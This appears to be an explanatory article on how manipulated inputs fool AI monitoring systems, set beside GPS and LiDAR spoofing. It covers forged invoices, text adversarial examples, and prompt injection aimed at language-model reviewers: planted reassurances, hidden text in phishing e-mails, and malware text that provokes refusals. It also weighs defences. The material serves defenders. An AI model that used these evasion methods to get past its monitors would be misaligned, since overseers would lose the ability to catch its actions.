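# Detecting manipulated inputs to AI monitoring systems

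## What is a manipulated input to an AI monitoring system?

An AI monitoring system reads records of what people, machines or other AI systems do, and approves, flags or blocks the activity. A monitor is the automated component that returns the verdict, or a score used to reach it. It can be a large language model, a small classifier or a fixed set of rules. A source is any record or sensor that gives a monitor information about the world. A manipulated input is anything a monitor reads that someone has shaped to make the monitor give a wrong verdict. The problem is older than large language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists demonstrations from 2004 against spam filters, which are also monitors.

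A company might use an AI agent to handle its bills. When an employee asks it to pay a supplier's latest invoice, the agent proposes a payment (recipient, bank account, amount, currency, reference) and attaches a short justification. Before any money moves, a monitor opens the invoice e-mail and compares it with the payment, field by field. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) describes a payment-approval experiment built around this case. In the experiment, the employee's request names the supplier but not the account or amount, so the monitor can check those two only against outside evidence.

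Now suppose the invoice e-mail is a forgery and carries a thief's account number. The agent copies the number into the payment, and the monitor approves the payment because it matches the e-mail. Zanolini calls a monitor fooled when it runs its intended code but returns a wrong verdict, a definition that also covers honest mistakes. A compromised monitor may behave in any way at all, for instance because an intruder controls it. Manipulated inputs produce fooled monitors, so inspecting the monitor's software will reveal nothing wrong.

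### From the event to the alarm

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of machine-learning security, describes a deployed system as a pipeline that collects inputs from sensors or data stores, processes them digitally, computes an output with a model, and passes the output to a person or machine that acts on it. In a self-driving car, a camera image becomes pixels, the model outputs "stop sign", and the car stops. In a network-intrusion detector, network events become traffic flows, the model outputs "attack", and the system filters further traffic from the source address.

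In the invoice example, the event is that a supplier delivered goods and the company now owes it, say, 4,000 euros. The supplier writes this down in a document, and the copy stored on a mail server is the record. The monitor's model converts the text of the record into long lists of numbers, its representation of the e-mail. It computes a score from this representation, perhaps a suspicion of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

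Someone who wants a wrong verdict can interfere at several points along this path. At the sensor or the document, they can make a camera receive light that misrepresents the scene, or write down an amount that nobody owes. At the stored record, an intruder with access to the mailbox can edit, replace or delete the e-mail. Outsiders can seldom change the representation directly, but they can choose an input whose representation the model will misread, and much of the research on fooling models concerns such inputs. Changing the event itself is not manipulation in this sense, because the verdict can still be correct: if a burglar gives up and goes home, the monitor is right to raise no alarm.

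To change the monitor's score or alarm without changing its input, an attacker has to corrupt the model or tamper with its output. Papernot and colleagues list these among the things an adversary can try, but both are attacks on the monitor, not on what it reads. Poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in a model's training data, is also an attack on the monitor. Vassilev and colleagues place it in the training stage, before the monitor has seen any invoices.

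### False signals, forged records and misleading content

In what is usually called physical spoofing, someone sends a sensor a false signal in the light, radio or sound it measures, so the manipulation happens before any data exist. For example, someone broadcasts counterfeit satellite-navigation signals, a truck's receiver computes a position in the wrong town, and the log stores that position. A search for edits to the log finds none, because no one has edited it. The invoice case involves no sensor, unless the company scans paper bills.

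A record is altered if somebody changed it after its author wrote it, and forged if its apparent author never wrote it. Altered and forged records include the e-mail with the thief's account number. They also include deletions, which are easy to overlook because they leave the monitor nothing suspicious to read.

The remaining kind is harder to classify because the record is authentic. The e-mail came from the supplier's own mailbox, nobody has altered it since, and every figure in it may be correct, but its content is meant to mislead the model. That content may be a persuasive false statement, such as a remark that the finance director has already approved the payment. Or it may be a prompt injection, which is an instruction planted in data so that a language model reading it will obey it as if it came from the operator. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its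 operator's instructions and the material it should examine as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases that exploits a similar flaw. They also use "prompt injection" for text that a system's own user types in, and call the planted variety indirect. The indirect variety is the relevant one for a monitor, which mostly reads other people's records.

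Outside text can determine what an AI does without misleading it. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which describes a method for limiting agents by tracing where the values in their actions came from, gives an example. A user asks an agent to read a file and pay the electricity bill in it. The file supplies both the amount and the account number, but the correct verdict is to allow the payment, because the user asked for it, it matches the bill, and the file only describes the bill, without giving orders or addressing the AI. These criteria separate a plain bill from a prompt injection. They would not stop a forged bill, which can meet all of them and still give the wrong account number.

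An input can also combine several kinds of manipulation. For example, a forged e-mail can contain an injected instruction, and a monitor that ignores the instruction may still treat the account number in the e-mail as genuine.

### What the manipulator wants, and who it is

A monitor can miss a problem by approving something bad, such as the payment to the thief, or raise a false alarm by blocking something good. Zanolini calls the attacker's two aims approve-bad and block-good, and gives an example of block-good in which the justification for a correct payment contains a fake security notice claiming that the supplier is under investigation. If the monitor blocks the payment because of the notice, an honest supplier goes unpaid and somebody has to spend time finding out why. People tend to forget this aim, since nothing is stolen. But a test that leaves it out will favour monitors that block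 too readily, because no item penalises them for doing so.

The manipulator can be an outsider who controls one or more sources. Vassilev and colleagues call this resource control, the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model will read while it runs. The manipulator can also be the monitored AI. The billing agent writes the justification, chooses the payment's fields, and in some systems also fetches the evidence. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), a test of agents that buy information for clients, starts from this problem. The agent spends the client's money and also controls what the client sees of the purchase, so checking the purchase requires the seller's terms and the payment record.

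It therefore matters who wrote each record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) works through an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every e-mail its document agent sends to outsiders. Three logs are relevant to this claim: the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of the permissions it granted, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. Only the gateway's log counts as the independent record, because every external e-mail has to pass through the gateway. The gateway would log an e-mail even if the agent left it out of its own log.

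The two kinds of author can be hard to tell apart. An honest agent may read a planted instruction, obey it, and then write a misleading justification. The monitor then reads text that the agent wrote but that serves the intentions of whoever planted the instruction.

Fraud can also occur without manipulated evidence. If an insider orders a payment that should not be made, but it is correct in form and matches the request and the records, a monitor that checks the payment against them will approve it. Zanolini sets such cases aside, along with those in which the requester has been hacked or a fraudster has persuaded an employee to request the payment.

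### Adversarial examples, in numbers and in text

One class of manipulated input has an exact definition. Let $f$ be a model that assigns a label to an input $x$, and suppose $f(x)$ is the right label. An adversarial example is an input $x+\delta$ for which

$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x).$$

Here $\delta$ is the change, $\|\delta\|$ is its size, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed. For an image, $x$ is the list of pixel brightnesses, and a common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and $\varepsilon = 8$, a pixel of 100 can take any value from 92 to 108.

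Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the same idea with a general set $S$ of allowed changes, and judge a model by its worst case within that set:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The loss $L$ measures how far the output of the model, with parameters $\theta$, is from the correct label $y$. An attacker searches for a $\delta$ that makes the loss large. Robust training searches for parameters that keep this worst-case loss small on average across inputs. If the loss stays small enough for every $\delta$ in $S$, no change in $S$ can fool the model on $x$, but changes outside $S$ still might.

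The limit $\varepsilon$ is based on the assumption that such a small change leaves the correct label unchanged. The forged account number is therefore different from an adversarial example. The monitor reads and compares the number correctly, but the e-mail gives false information about the supplier, so even a model with no adversarial examples would approve the theft.

Text needs its own version, because nobody can add 0.01 to a word. Vassilev and colleagues name the two complications: text is discrete, and the altered text has to respect the meaning. One can replace the ball around $x$ with a set $A(x)$ of texts that mean the same as $x$ for the purpose at hand, and call $x'$ adversarial if

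$$x' \in A(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

A monitor might receive two invoice e-mails that give the same supplier, account, amount and reference in different words. Both support the payment, but the monitor approves it after reading the first and blocks it after reading the second. If someone chose the second wording for that effect, it is a text adversarial example. The number of changed characters is a poor measure of how large a change is, since changing one digit of the account number alters the correct verdict and changing the greeting does not. Prompt injection does not require the change to be small, and the planted text may be a page long.

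### Detecting, resisting and authenticating

Suppose a payment is correct but the invoice e-mail contains a planted line meant to discredit the supplier. A monitor that still approves the payment has resisted the input, even if it did not detect the manipulation. A detector instead flags the e-mail as manipulated, and the company still has to decide whether to pay. Authentication establishes who wrote a record and whether anyone has changed it since, for instance with a digital signature. A signature check would fail if someone inserted the line in transit, but it would pass if a disgruntled clerk at the supplier wrote it, even though the text would be just as misleading.

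In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) disputes the impression that detecting adversarial examples is easier than resisting them. Detection looks easier because a detector may decline to answer, while a resistant monitor has to be right.

Looking for unusual inputs is a common shortcut, but it can flag honest inputs and miss manipulated ones. Researchers call data out-of-distribution when they come from a different time, place or set of conditions than the model's training data. An honest invoice from a new supplier, with an unfamiliar layout and a foreign currency, is out-of-distribution. Mądry and colleagues, however, describe adversarial examples as almost indistinguishable from natural data, and a forger who copies a genuine invoice and changes one line produces an ordinary-looking invoice. Unusual inputs can still be worth checking.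 Vassilev and colleagues mention a commercial detector of phishing pages that sends uncertain cases to human analysts rather than treating uncertainty as proof of an attack.

### Counting a detector's errors

Imagine a detector that has examined 1,050 invoice e-mails, of which 50 were manipulated. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
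| Manipulated | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The miss rate is the share of manipulated inputs that it lets through, here 10 of 50, or 20%. "Clean" describes the e-mail, not the payment. If a genuine invoice shows that the agent may be about to pay the wrong account, the detector should not flag the e-mail, but the monitor should block the payment.

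Both rates depend on the threshold. If the company lowers it, the detector still flags everything it flagged before and may flag more, so the miss rate falls or stays the same and the false alarm rate rises or stays the same. AUROC summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen manipulated input above a randomly chosen clean one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three manipulated e-mails score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The manipulated e-mail scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of manipulated inputs caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes.

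All these figures describe the particular inputs in the test. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Zanolini's adaptive attacker knows the monitors and the rule that combines their verdicts before choosing the input. Vassilev and colleagues classify adaptive attacks as white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, as opposed to black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to send it queries. Such knowledge matters because, if the ten missed e-mails in the table were all forgeries of one type, an attacker who learns this will send only that type, and the same detector, at the same threshold, may then miss nearly all of them.

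## How does it differ from spoofing a physical sensor?

A false signal, such as the counterfeit broadcast that misled the truck's receiver, has to travel through physical space to reach a sensor, whereas a forged invoice is already data when a monitor reads it. The signal arrives from a particular direction, with a particular strength and after a delay. Several defences against physical spoofing depend on measuring these properties.

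### How counterfeit signals capture a navigation receiver

A satellite-navigation receiver, such as the GPS chip in a phone, computes its position from the travel times of radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts a navigation message containing its orbit and the time of sending. The receiver notes when the message arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. The receiver's clock is cheap and slightly wrong, which shifts every distance by the same amount, so engineers call the uncorrected distance a pseudorange. For satellite $j$ it is

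$$\rho_j = \|\mathbf{x}_r - \mathbf{x}_j\| + c\,b_r,$$

where $\mathbf{x}_r$ is the position of the receiver, $\mathbf{x}_j$ the position of the satellite, $c$ the speed of light and $b_r$ the error of the receiver's clock. The receiver has four unknowns to solve for, three coordinates and the clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond. If one signal arrives a microsecond late, its pseudorange is 300 metres too long.

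Civilian navigation signals are easy to imitate because their format is public. A crude attack drowns out the real signals, and the computed position may jump, which is a warning. A gradual capture avoids this jump by starting with counterfeit signals that agree with the real ones, so the receiver still computes the correct position. The attacker then strengthens the counterfeit signals until the receiver follows them, and only then makes the computed position drift. In 2013, engineering students from the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated this method by changing the course of a yacht they were aboard.

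Spoofing has since become routine in some regions. The European Commission (2025) reported that a growing number of users, including some in civil aviation, experience position errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, often without realising it. It named the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East as affected regions.

Signal strength can reveal a GPS spoofer. *Cryptography Is Not Enough* (Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues, 2022) puts the typical strength of a GPS signal on the ground at −127.5 dBm, which is less than a millionth of a billionth of a watt. A spoofer has to overpower that signal, so a receiver can treat an unusually strong one as suspect. The test is weaker against a gradual capture, in which the spoofer raises its power slowly.

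A signal's arrival angle is harder to fake. Real satellites are spread across the sky, but a single transmitter sends all its fake satellite signals from one spot, often near the horizon. An array of antennas can measure the direction of each signal. A cheaper antenna can weaken any signal that comes from the horizon.

Vehicles can check a satellite position against readings from their other sensors. A car's wheel speed and steering angle imply a path, which should match the path on the map. Two cars driving in a line can compare the distance between their satellite positions with the gap their radar measures. If the two distances differ by more than a set threshold, the driver gets a warning.

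### What a signature on a navigation message can show

Galileo, the European Union's navigation system, lets receivers check who wrote a message. The EU's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) sets out the terms of this service, which became operational on 24 July 2025.

OSNMA uses keys that become public after a delay. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data and then a tag, a short code computed from the data and a secret key. In the standard case, it broadcasts the key in the next 30-second block. The receiver recomputes the tag with this key and accepts the data if the two tags match. Nobody else can produce a valid tag until the key is public.

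The keys form a chain. The operator starts from a random secret key $K_N$ and computes each of the others from its neighbour with a hash function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse:

$$K_i = \text{Hash}(K_{i+1}).$$

The satellites release the keys in the opposite order, starting from the $K_0$ end. A receiver hashes each new key repeatedly until it reaches one it has already verified, and it verifies the first key using Galileo's digital signature. Someone who has collected all the old keys still cannot compute the next one.

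Once a key is public, however, anyone can use it to make valid tags for false data. The receiver therefore has to reject data that rely on an outdated key, and for this it needs to know roughly what time it is. It accepts a message only if

$$|t_{\text{local}} - t_{\text{Galileo}}| < B,$$

where $t_{\text{local}}$ is the time on its own reference clock, $t_{\text{Galileo}}$ is the time in the message and $B$ is the clock error that the manufacturer allows for.

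The European Space Agency tested receivers with OSNMA, Galileo's service for authenticating navigation messages, at Jammertest, an annual outdoor campaign in Norway where participants face live spoofing and jamming. According to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026), the receivers distinguished authentic navigation messages from maliciously modified ones. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU must have a tachograph, the device that records driving times, with OSNMA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). The service lets a receiver detect navigation data that lack valid authentication but, as the Service Centre acknowledges, does not prevent spoofing.

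A receiver computes its position from the content of the messages and their arrival times, but OSNMA authenticates only the content. The European Union document marks data as authenticated and ranging, the measurement of distance, as not authenticated. It does not guarantee that a position computed by a receiver is authentic. It also restricts the service to uses that do not affect the safety of human life, unless certified or otherwise approved equipment complements the service.

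Motallebighomi and colleagues demonstrated the gap by leaving every message intact and changing only the arrival times. In the equation above, delaying all signals equally changes only the clock error $b_r$, but delaying them unequally changes the computed position. Their two test receivers, one commercial and one built in software, computed positions almost 4,000 kilometres from the true one. Neither checked signatures, since commercial receivers could not do so at the time. But the messages would have passed a signature check, because they were genuine and reached the receiver within 24 milliseconds, long before the key was released. The researchers assumed that the receiver runs no test of the signal itself, such as the angle test.

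Defenders can also exploit the spoofer's need to act quickly. To stay in step with signals that a receiver is already tracking, a spoofer must retransmit them with almost no delay, so it has to guess each unpredictable bit of the authentication data before receiving all of it. *Detection of Replay Attacks to GNSS based on Partial Correlations* (2020) shows that this guessing slightly distorts the signal, and proposes five detectors that compare the signal's predictable parts with its unpredictable ones. The best detector caught such attacks with high probability even in conditions that favoured the spoofer, but the receiver must already have a reasonably good view of the real satellites.

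The reference clock is a separate weakness. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, tested four receivers that check Galileo's authentication data, two of them commercial. All four accepted false positions and times as authenticated when the attacker could also change their reference clocks. The attack worked without breaking the cryptography, because the inequality compares the signal's time with the reference clock and is satisfied when both are wrong by the same amount. The forged times had to be in the past because nobody outside Galileo has the future keys, so a clock the attacker could not change would expose the deception.

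Galileo plans to authenticate ranging too. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* gives 3 December 2025 as the start date for internal tests and 2026 as the year for the final configuration. In July 2026 the centre still described the service as a future addition.

### Phantom and missing objects in a laser scanner

Many self-driving cars carry a LiDAR, a scanner that sends out laser pulses and times their return. If a pulse comes back after a time $\Delta t$, the scanner computes the distance to the object as

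$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}.$$

An echo from an object ten metres away returns after about 67 nanoseconds. The scanner repeats this measurement in many directions to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the points where light bounced back. Software then searches the cloud for cars and pedestrians.

Someone can create false points by shining a laser at the scanner, but time of flight makes this difficult. An error of seven nanoseconds moves a point by about a metre, and the pulse has to arrive while the scanner is receiving from the right direction. In *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues add that attackers can insert only a limited number of points over a narrow range of angles, and that newer scanners have countermeasures. Faking an object less than five metres away remains difficult against modern sensors and robust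 detection software. They consider attacks at medium range feasible, because the car's own predictions can turn a more distant false object into an apparent collision.

A false object affects a car's driving only if it survives the comparison with other sensors and then changes the planned path, so not every fooled sensor should be counted as a fooled car. Similarly, misreading one record may or may not change a monitor's verdict.

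Mirrors avoid the timing problem because they redirect the car's own light. A pulse that hits a mirror five metres away and then a wall three metres from the mirror returns by the same route. The scanner calculates position as if the light had travelled in a straight line, so it records an object eight metres away, behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. A mirror can also hide an object by sending the pulse elsewhere. The time of flight is correct in both cases, so a test for badly timed pulses will find none.

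Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tried this with a real car and about $60 worth of mirrors, in a closed car park and on the adjacent road. In the hiding trials, the car stood four metres from a traffic cone half a metre tall. The cone appeared as a dense cluster of points without a mirror, but the cluster was absent in every mirror configuration they tried, and the driving software marked the spot as free road.

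In the phantom trials, the car approached the mirrors at 8 km/h. With the smallest set of mirrors, the software labelled the phantom object "unknown". With larger sets, it labelled the object a "car", with a confidence of 65% and then 74%. When the researchers let the software drive, with a safety driver on board, the car stopped for the phantom. In a simulation at somewhat higher speed, the sudden braking led to a collision with the vehicle behind. All the outdoor tests were at low speed in clear, dry weather with one family of scanners, so they do not show how well the trick would work on a motorway or in rain.

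The same researchers mounted a thermal camera on the car. A phantom gives off no heat, and in their example image the place where the scanner reported a vehicle was as warm as the ground around it. In the hiding case, the mirror showed up as a cool rectangle on warm asphalt. They give no false alarm or miss rates for this check. They note that hot weather can erase the contrast and that a thermal camera's resolution is too low to pick out small or distant mirrors. A concrete block left in the road overnight may also be no warmer than the road, so the absence of a warm object is good evidence against a running car but much weaker evidence against obstacles in general.

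### Why the camera cannot simply overrule the scanner

Yahia and colleagues warn against a seemingly easier check, in which the software deletes a car that the scanner reports if an ordinary camera shows an empty road, because sensors also disagree when nobody is attacking them. In the dark, a camera can miss a real obstacle that the scanner detects clearly, and the software would discard the obstacle as a phantom. Conversely, a reflective road sign can be obvious in a camera image but return only a few points to the scanner.

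As a hypothetical example, suppose that on night drives a scanner detects 10,000 real obstacles and one phantom, and the camera misses 2% of the real ones. The naive rule of discarding anything the camera doesn't confirm would remove the phantom and 200 real obstacles. Yahia and colleagues suggest that the car instead lower its confidence in the disputed object or slow down until later readings resolve the disagreement. They describe this as a concept and did not test it in a working vehicle. The ambiguity also helps a mirror attack, since a phantom without a matching camera image looks like an ordinary sensor failure, and a cautious car may brake for it anyway.

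An attacker could try to deceive a car's camera and scanner at once. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) describes what this would require. The two false signals must show the same object in the same place and arrive within the same processing cycle, usually tens of milliseconds. The attacker needs a line of sight to both sensors and a good estimate of how they are aligned with each other. Both signals have to move with the car, and strong sunlight can weaken one of them. Khan and Hasan did not build equipment to do this. They inserted matching false data into 400 recorded driving scenes, which tests whether the software would accept a perfectly coordinated deception, but not whether anyone could produce one on a road. Adding sensors helps to the extent that it forces an attacker to meet more requirements like these, and helps much less if one action can deceive all the sensors.

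### Patches and stickers

A printed patch or sticker on a traffic sign is a mixed case. Khan and Hasan list such patches among the known attacks on camera-based perception, in which a model misclassifies the altered sign. The delivery is physical because someone has to attach the sticker, but the camera works correctly and produces an accurate image of a sign with a sticker on it. Only the model's classification of the image is wrong, as with the adversarial examples in the previous section.

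A patch may change some pixels completely, so it does not fit the definition with the small limit $\varepsilon$. It needs a different set of allowed changes, in which the pixels inside a small region may take any printable value and the rest stay as they are. The patch is still physically constrained, because it has to work from several distances and angles, in sun and in shade. Tests of the signal don't detect it, because the light arrives from the right direction at the right time and a laser scanner correctly measures a flat sign on a post. A defender can make the model more robust, or consult a source that does not depend on the picture, such as a map that lists a stop sign at that junction.

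### Physical and digital manipulation compared

| | Physical spoofing | Printed patch or sticker | Digital manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it enters | In the signal, before the sensor produces data | In the scene; the sensor records it correctly and the model misreads it | In a record or in text that the monitor reads |
| Access needed | A position near the sensor, or a transmitter strong enough to reach it | Brief access to a surface that the camera will film | The ability to write to a source, which may only require sending an e-mail |
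| What limits it | Geometry, timing, power and weather | Viewing angle, distance and light | Access rights, required formats and other records that disagree |
| Cost of repeating it | Equipment in each place, though one transmitter can affect a whole area | One print and one visit for each place | Almost nothing for each further copy |
| Evidence left | Often little once the signal stops, unless someone recorded it; a mirror stays until someone removes it | The patch itself and every image of it | The record itself, which may look perfectly ordinary |

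In physical spoofing, being on site is harder than buying the equipment. The mirrors cost about 60 dollars, and Motallebighomi and colleagues put the hardware for spoofing ordinary GPS at less than 100 dollars. But someone has to bring the mirrors to the right street before the car comes past, and a setup that worked one day may fail the next because of rain. A forger, by contrast, can send the same invoice to a thousand companies from a desk. A forger who has a copy of the monitor's model, or can query it, can also try many wordings in private and send only the one that works. Satellite navigation is a partial exception, since one powerful transmitter can mislead every receiver in range.

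Sensor spoofing and e-mail forgery leave different evidence. Once a spoofer switches off the transmitter, nobody can measure the direction or strength of its signal. The truck's log contains the computed positions, but unless the receiver also stored measurements of the signal, an investigator can only check whether those positions are plausible, for instance whether the truck could have driven that far in the time. A forged e-mail stays in the mailbox, where investigators can still examine it, but it may contain no sign of forgery. A tamper-evident log would not reveal the forgery either, because it only shows whether anyone has changed the e-mail since it arrived.

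Physical defences work because the attacker has to imitate a real event, and it is hard to get every detail right. The counterfeit satellite signals all come from one direction, and the phantom car is as cold as the road. In a forged invoice, however, the thief's account number has as many characters as the supplier's and reaches the monitor through the same mail server, at the same speed and in the same format. Measuring the text as a signal therefore cannot distinguish a forged invoice from a real one, or a false note that the finance director has approved the payment from a true one. To detect the forgery, a monitor needs a record that the forger did not write, such as the account number the company used for last year's payments. To detect the false note, it needs either such a record or a model that recognises what the note is meant to make it do.

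## Can a language-model monitor resist text addressed to it?

Prompt injection works on a language-model monitor because the operator's instructions and the record reach the model as one text. If $p$ is the instructions and $x$ the record, the model computes its verdict from

$$z = [p;\, x],$$

where the brackets mean that one text follows the other. The model splits $z$ into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and all the tokens go through the same computation. Nothing in the arithmetic gives the tokens of $p$ authority over those of $x$. The model has only a learned tendency to follow text that looks like an instruction from its operator. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, gives the example of a scanner for software packages, whose operator tells the model that it is a malware analyst and pastes the suspect file in directly afterwards.

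Planted commands need different treatment from persuasive content, such as a fake citation or a reassurance that somebody has already checked the work. A monitor should never follow a command it finds in a record, but it should weigh a citation according to whether it is genuine. Honest records are full of citations, approvals and reassurances, so a monitor that disregarded all of them would lose much of its evidence.

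### Notices to AI reviewers in real scripts

Cloudflare, a company that runs customers' scripts on its network, uses language models to look for malicious or abusive ones. Its *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts found in March 2026 that contained notices giving AI reviewers false assurances about the code. To measure the effect of such notices, Cloudflare's researchers added them in varying ways to 100 scripts they had confirmed as malicious or abusive, then collected verdicts from seven models over 18,400 calls.

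The models flagged 67.3% of the scripts on average without any added notices, and 53.3% under the conditions that most favoured the attacker. The average miss rate therefore rose from 32.7% to 46.7%. This is a serious loss, but the models missed almost a third of the scripts even without the notices. The effect varied widely between models. One of the cheaper models went from flagging 90% of the scripts to 67%, so its miss rate more than tripled, while sparing use of the notices barely affected one of the flagship models.

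Heavy use of the notices backfired because the models treated conspicuous notices as a sign of fraud, and detection reached 99%. However, all 100 scripts were malicious, so a model that flagged every script containing a notice would have scored perfectly. The experiment cannot show how often the same models would flag an honest script. Cloudflare recognises the risk of false alarms and recommends comparing a script's claims about its own safety with what the code does, so that legitimate AI applications with over-eager documentation don't count as attacks. One model flagged scripts 14 percentage points more often when the notices were in Russian, which is worrying for honest programmers who write their comments in Russian.

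Script size weakened detection more than persuasion did. The models caught nearly all of the smallest malicious scripts but only 12 to 18% of the largest, with or without planted notices. Some large scripts were too long for a model to read at once. Others fit, but the model failed to find a few malicious lines among so much harmless code.

Cloudflare's simplest recommendation is to delete a script's comments before the model reads it. Comments are notes for human readers that the computer ignores when it runs the script, so deleting them removes a place to hide messages without changing what the script does. Names in the code can also carry messages, so the company suggests replacing them with neutral ones. An e-mail monitor has no equivalent step, because the words of an e-mail are the evidence it has to examine, but it can treat text that a human recipient cannot see as suspicious.

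### Hidden text in phishing e-mails and malware

In May 2026 Bertiger and Wescott, of the e-mail security company Sublime Security, described two phishing e-mails that contained text hidden from the human reader. In one, the hidden text was part of a sportswear newsletter, and in the other it was a passage from a romance novel. Neither text gave an instruction or made any claim about the e-mail. The senders apparently hoped that so much harmless material would make the whole message look harmless to a model. Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, but it falls outside the definition used here, which requires an instruction.

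Sublime's system caught both e-mails. It had other evidence, such as suspicious links, urgent language and a sender who had never written to the recipient before. Wescott told IT Brew, a news site for IT professionals, "We did not see it work", but said he could imagine a situation in which it would. Sublime could describe only the e-mails its product caught, so its account leaves out any it missed. Wescott advised companies to treat a language model as one layer of security among several.

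OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), a later entry in an incident database, seems to contradict him. It reports that researchers at the security company Barracuda identified more than a million phishing e-mails with hidden harmless text, which got past both traditional and AI-based filters. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and it does not identify the filters that failed or give the share of the e-mails they stopped. The number of these e-mails is good evidence that criminals think the trick is worth trying, but much weaker evidence that it works.

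Planted commands are rarer in e-mail. Bertiger and Wescott report that text openly telling a model to ignore its instructions makes up less than 1% of the prompt injection they see. A month after their post, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) described a real password-stealing campaign whose e-mails contained hidden text aimed at AI scanners. Sublime, where Scholten and Filar work, flagged these e-mails as well. The signals included the hidden text, a link that redirected to a malicious site, and an unrelated conversation pasted below the message.

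Malware analysis has a slightly longer record. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malicious program containing a command aimed at AI analysts, and reports that the command failed against some models. Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls this the first documented case and says the evasion failed. The security company Koi later found a package in npm, the public library of JavaScript code, containing a request that AI scanners treat the code as legitimate. Koi's scanner looks for such requests and flagged this one.

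A clumsy command can make detection easier, because honest developers have little reason to put appeals to a reviewer in their software. But if the monitor rejects every record that contains a planted command, an attacker can plant commands in good records to get them blocked (a block-good attack).

### When the monitor gives no verdict

Cohen's malware was a version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages. Its planted text was meant to make the scanner decline to discuss the file at all, rather than to get a clean verdict. The text imitated material that AI companies train or configure their systems to refuse.

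Cohen, who works for the security company JFrog, gave the same file to several models in the ways people normally use them. Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis in every setup he tried. Gemini's filter blocked it when he used the programming interface, but the Gemini chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen running on a local computer read the file to the end and reported both the planted text and the malicious code. In the blocked cases, Cohen sometimes saw a correct analysis forming before the filter replaced it with a refusal. He tested only one file in a handful of configurations, and companies adjust their filters often, so the results are not a reliable ranking of the models.

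The damage depends on how the surrounding software handles a refusal. If it treats "no answer" as "nothing found", the malware passes. Cloudflare saw a similar problem when conspicuous notices caused two of the flagship models to return garbled text or refusals instead of a verdict in the required format. A pipeline that blocks only on an explicit verdict would let those inputs through.

Missing verdicts can also distort a test. Suppose a monitor examines 100 malicious files, flags 80, passes 5 and gives no verdict on 15. If the tester leaves out the missing verdicts, the miss rate is 5 of 85, or about 6%. If the software lets those 15 files through, the miss rate is 20%. Cloudflare left malformed answers out of the comparison that produced the fall from 67.3% to 53.3%, so a pipeline that uses the same models and lets files through when the answer is malformed could do worse than those figures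 suggest.

Cohen proposes sending every refusal to another kind of analysis or to a person. Simple rules would have been enough to flag this package, since it supposedly contained only type definitions yet ran a program on installation. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), a blog post on malware with the same trick, similarly argues that checks which match known code patterns or watch a program's behaviour still work, because refusal-provoking text doesn't affect them.

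### Marking the untrusted text

The easiest defence is to put delimiters (marker strings) around the record and tell the model to examine the text between them, not act on it. Cohen recommends this for scanners. The delimiters need to be unpredictable to the record's author, who could otherwise write a closing delimiter and continue as if speaking for the operator. Even then, the model must have learned to treat the delimiters as boundaries, because they are tokens in the same stream as the record.

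*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested AI judges, which are language models that score answers or pick the better of two, a task close to a monitor's. Subramanian gave every judge the answers in labelled sections and told it to ignore any instructions or claims about grading inside them. He then added a note to the wrong answer, addressed to the evaluator and vouching for that answer. The share of previously correct verdicts that the note reversed ranged from 0% to 77.3% across judges. Labels and a warning were therefore not enough to protect some models, though the test does not isolate the effect of either because every judge received both.

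Marking raises no alarms, so it has no false alarm rate. It may make the monitor do worse on clean records, which a tester has to measure separately.

### Separate detectors and known-answer tests

A separate detector reads the record before the monitor does and decides whether it contains planted text. The detector can be a small trained classifier or another language model asked only this question. This separates detection from monitoring, but a language-model detector also has to read the suspect text, which can address it too.

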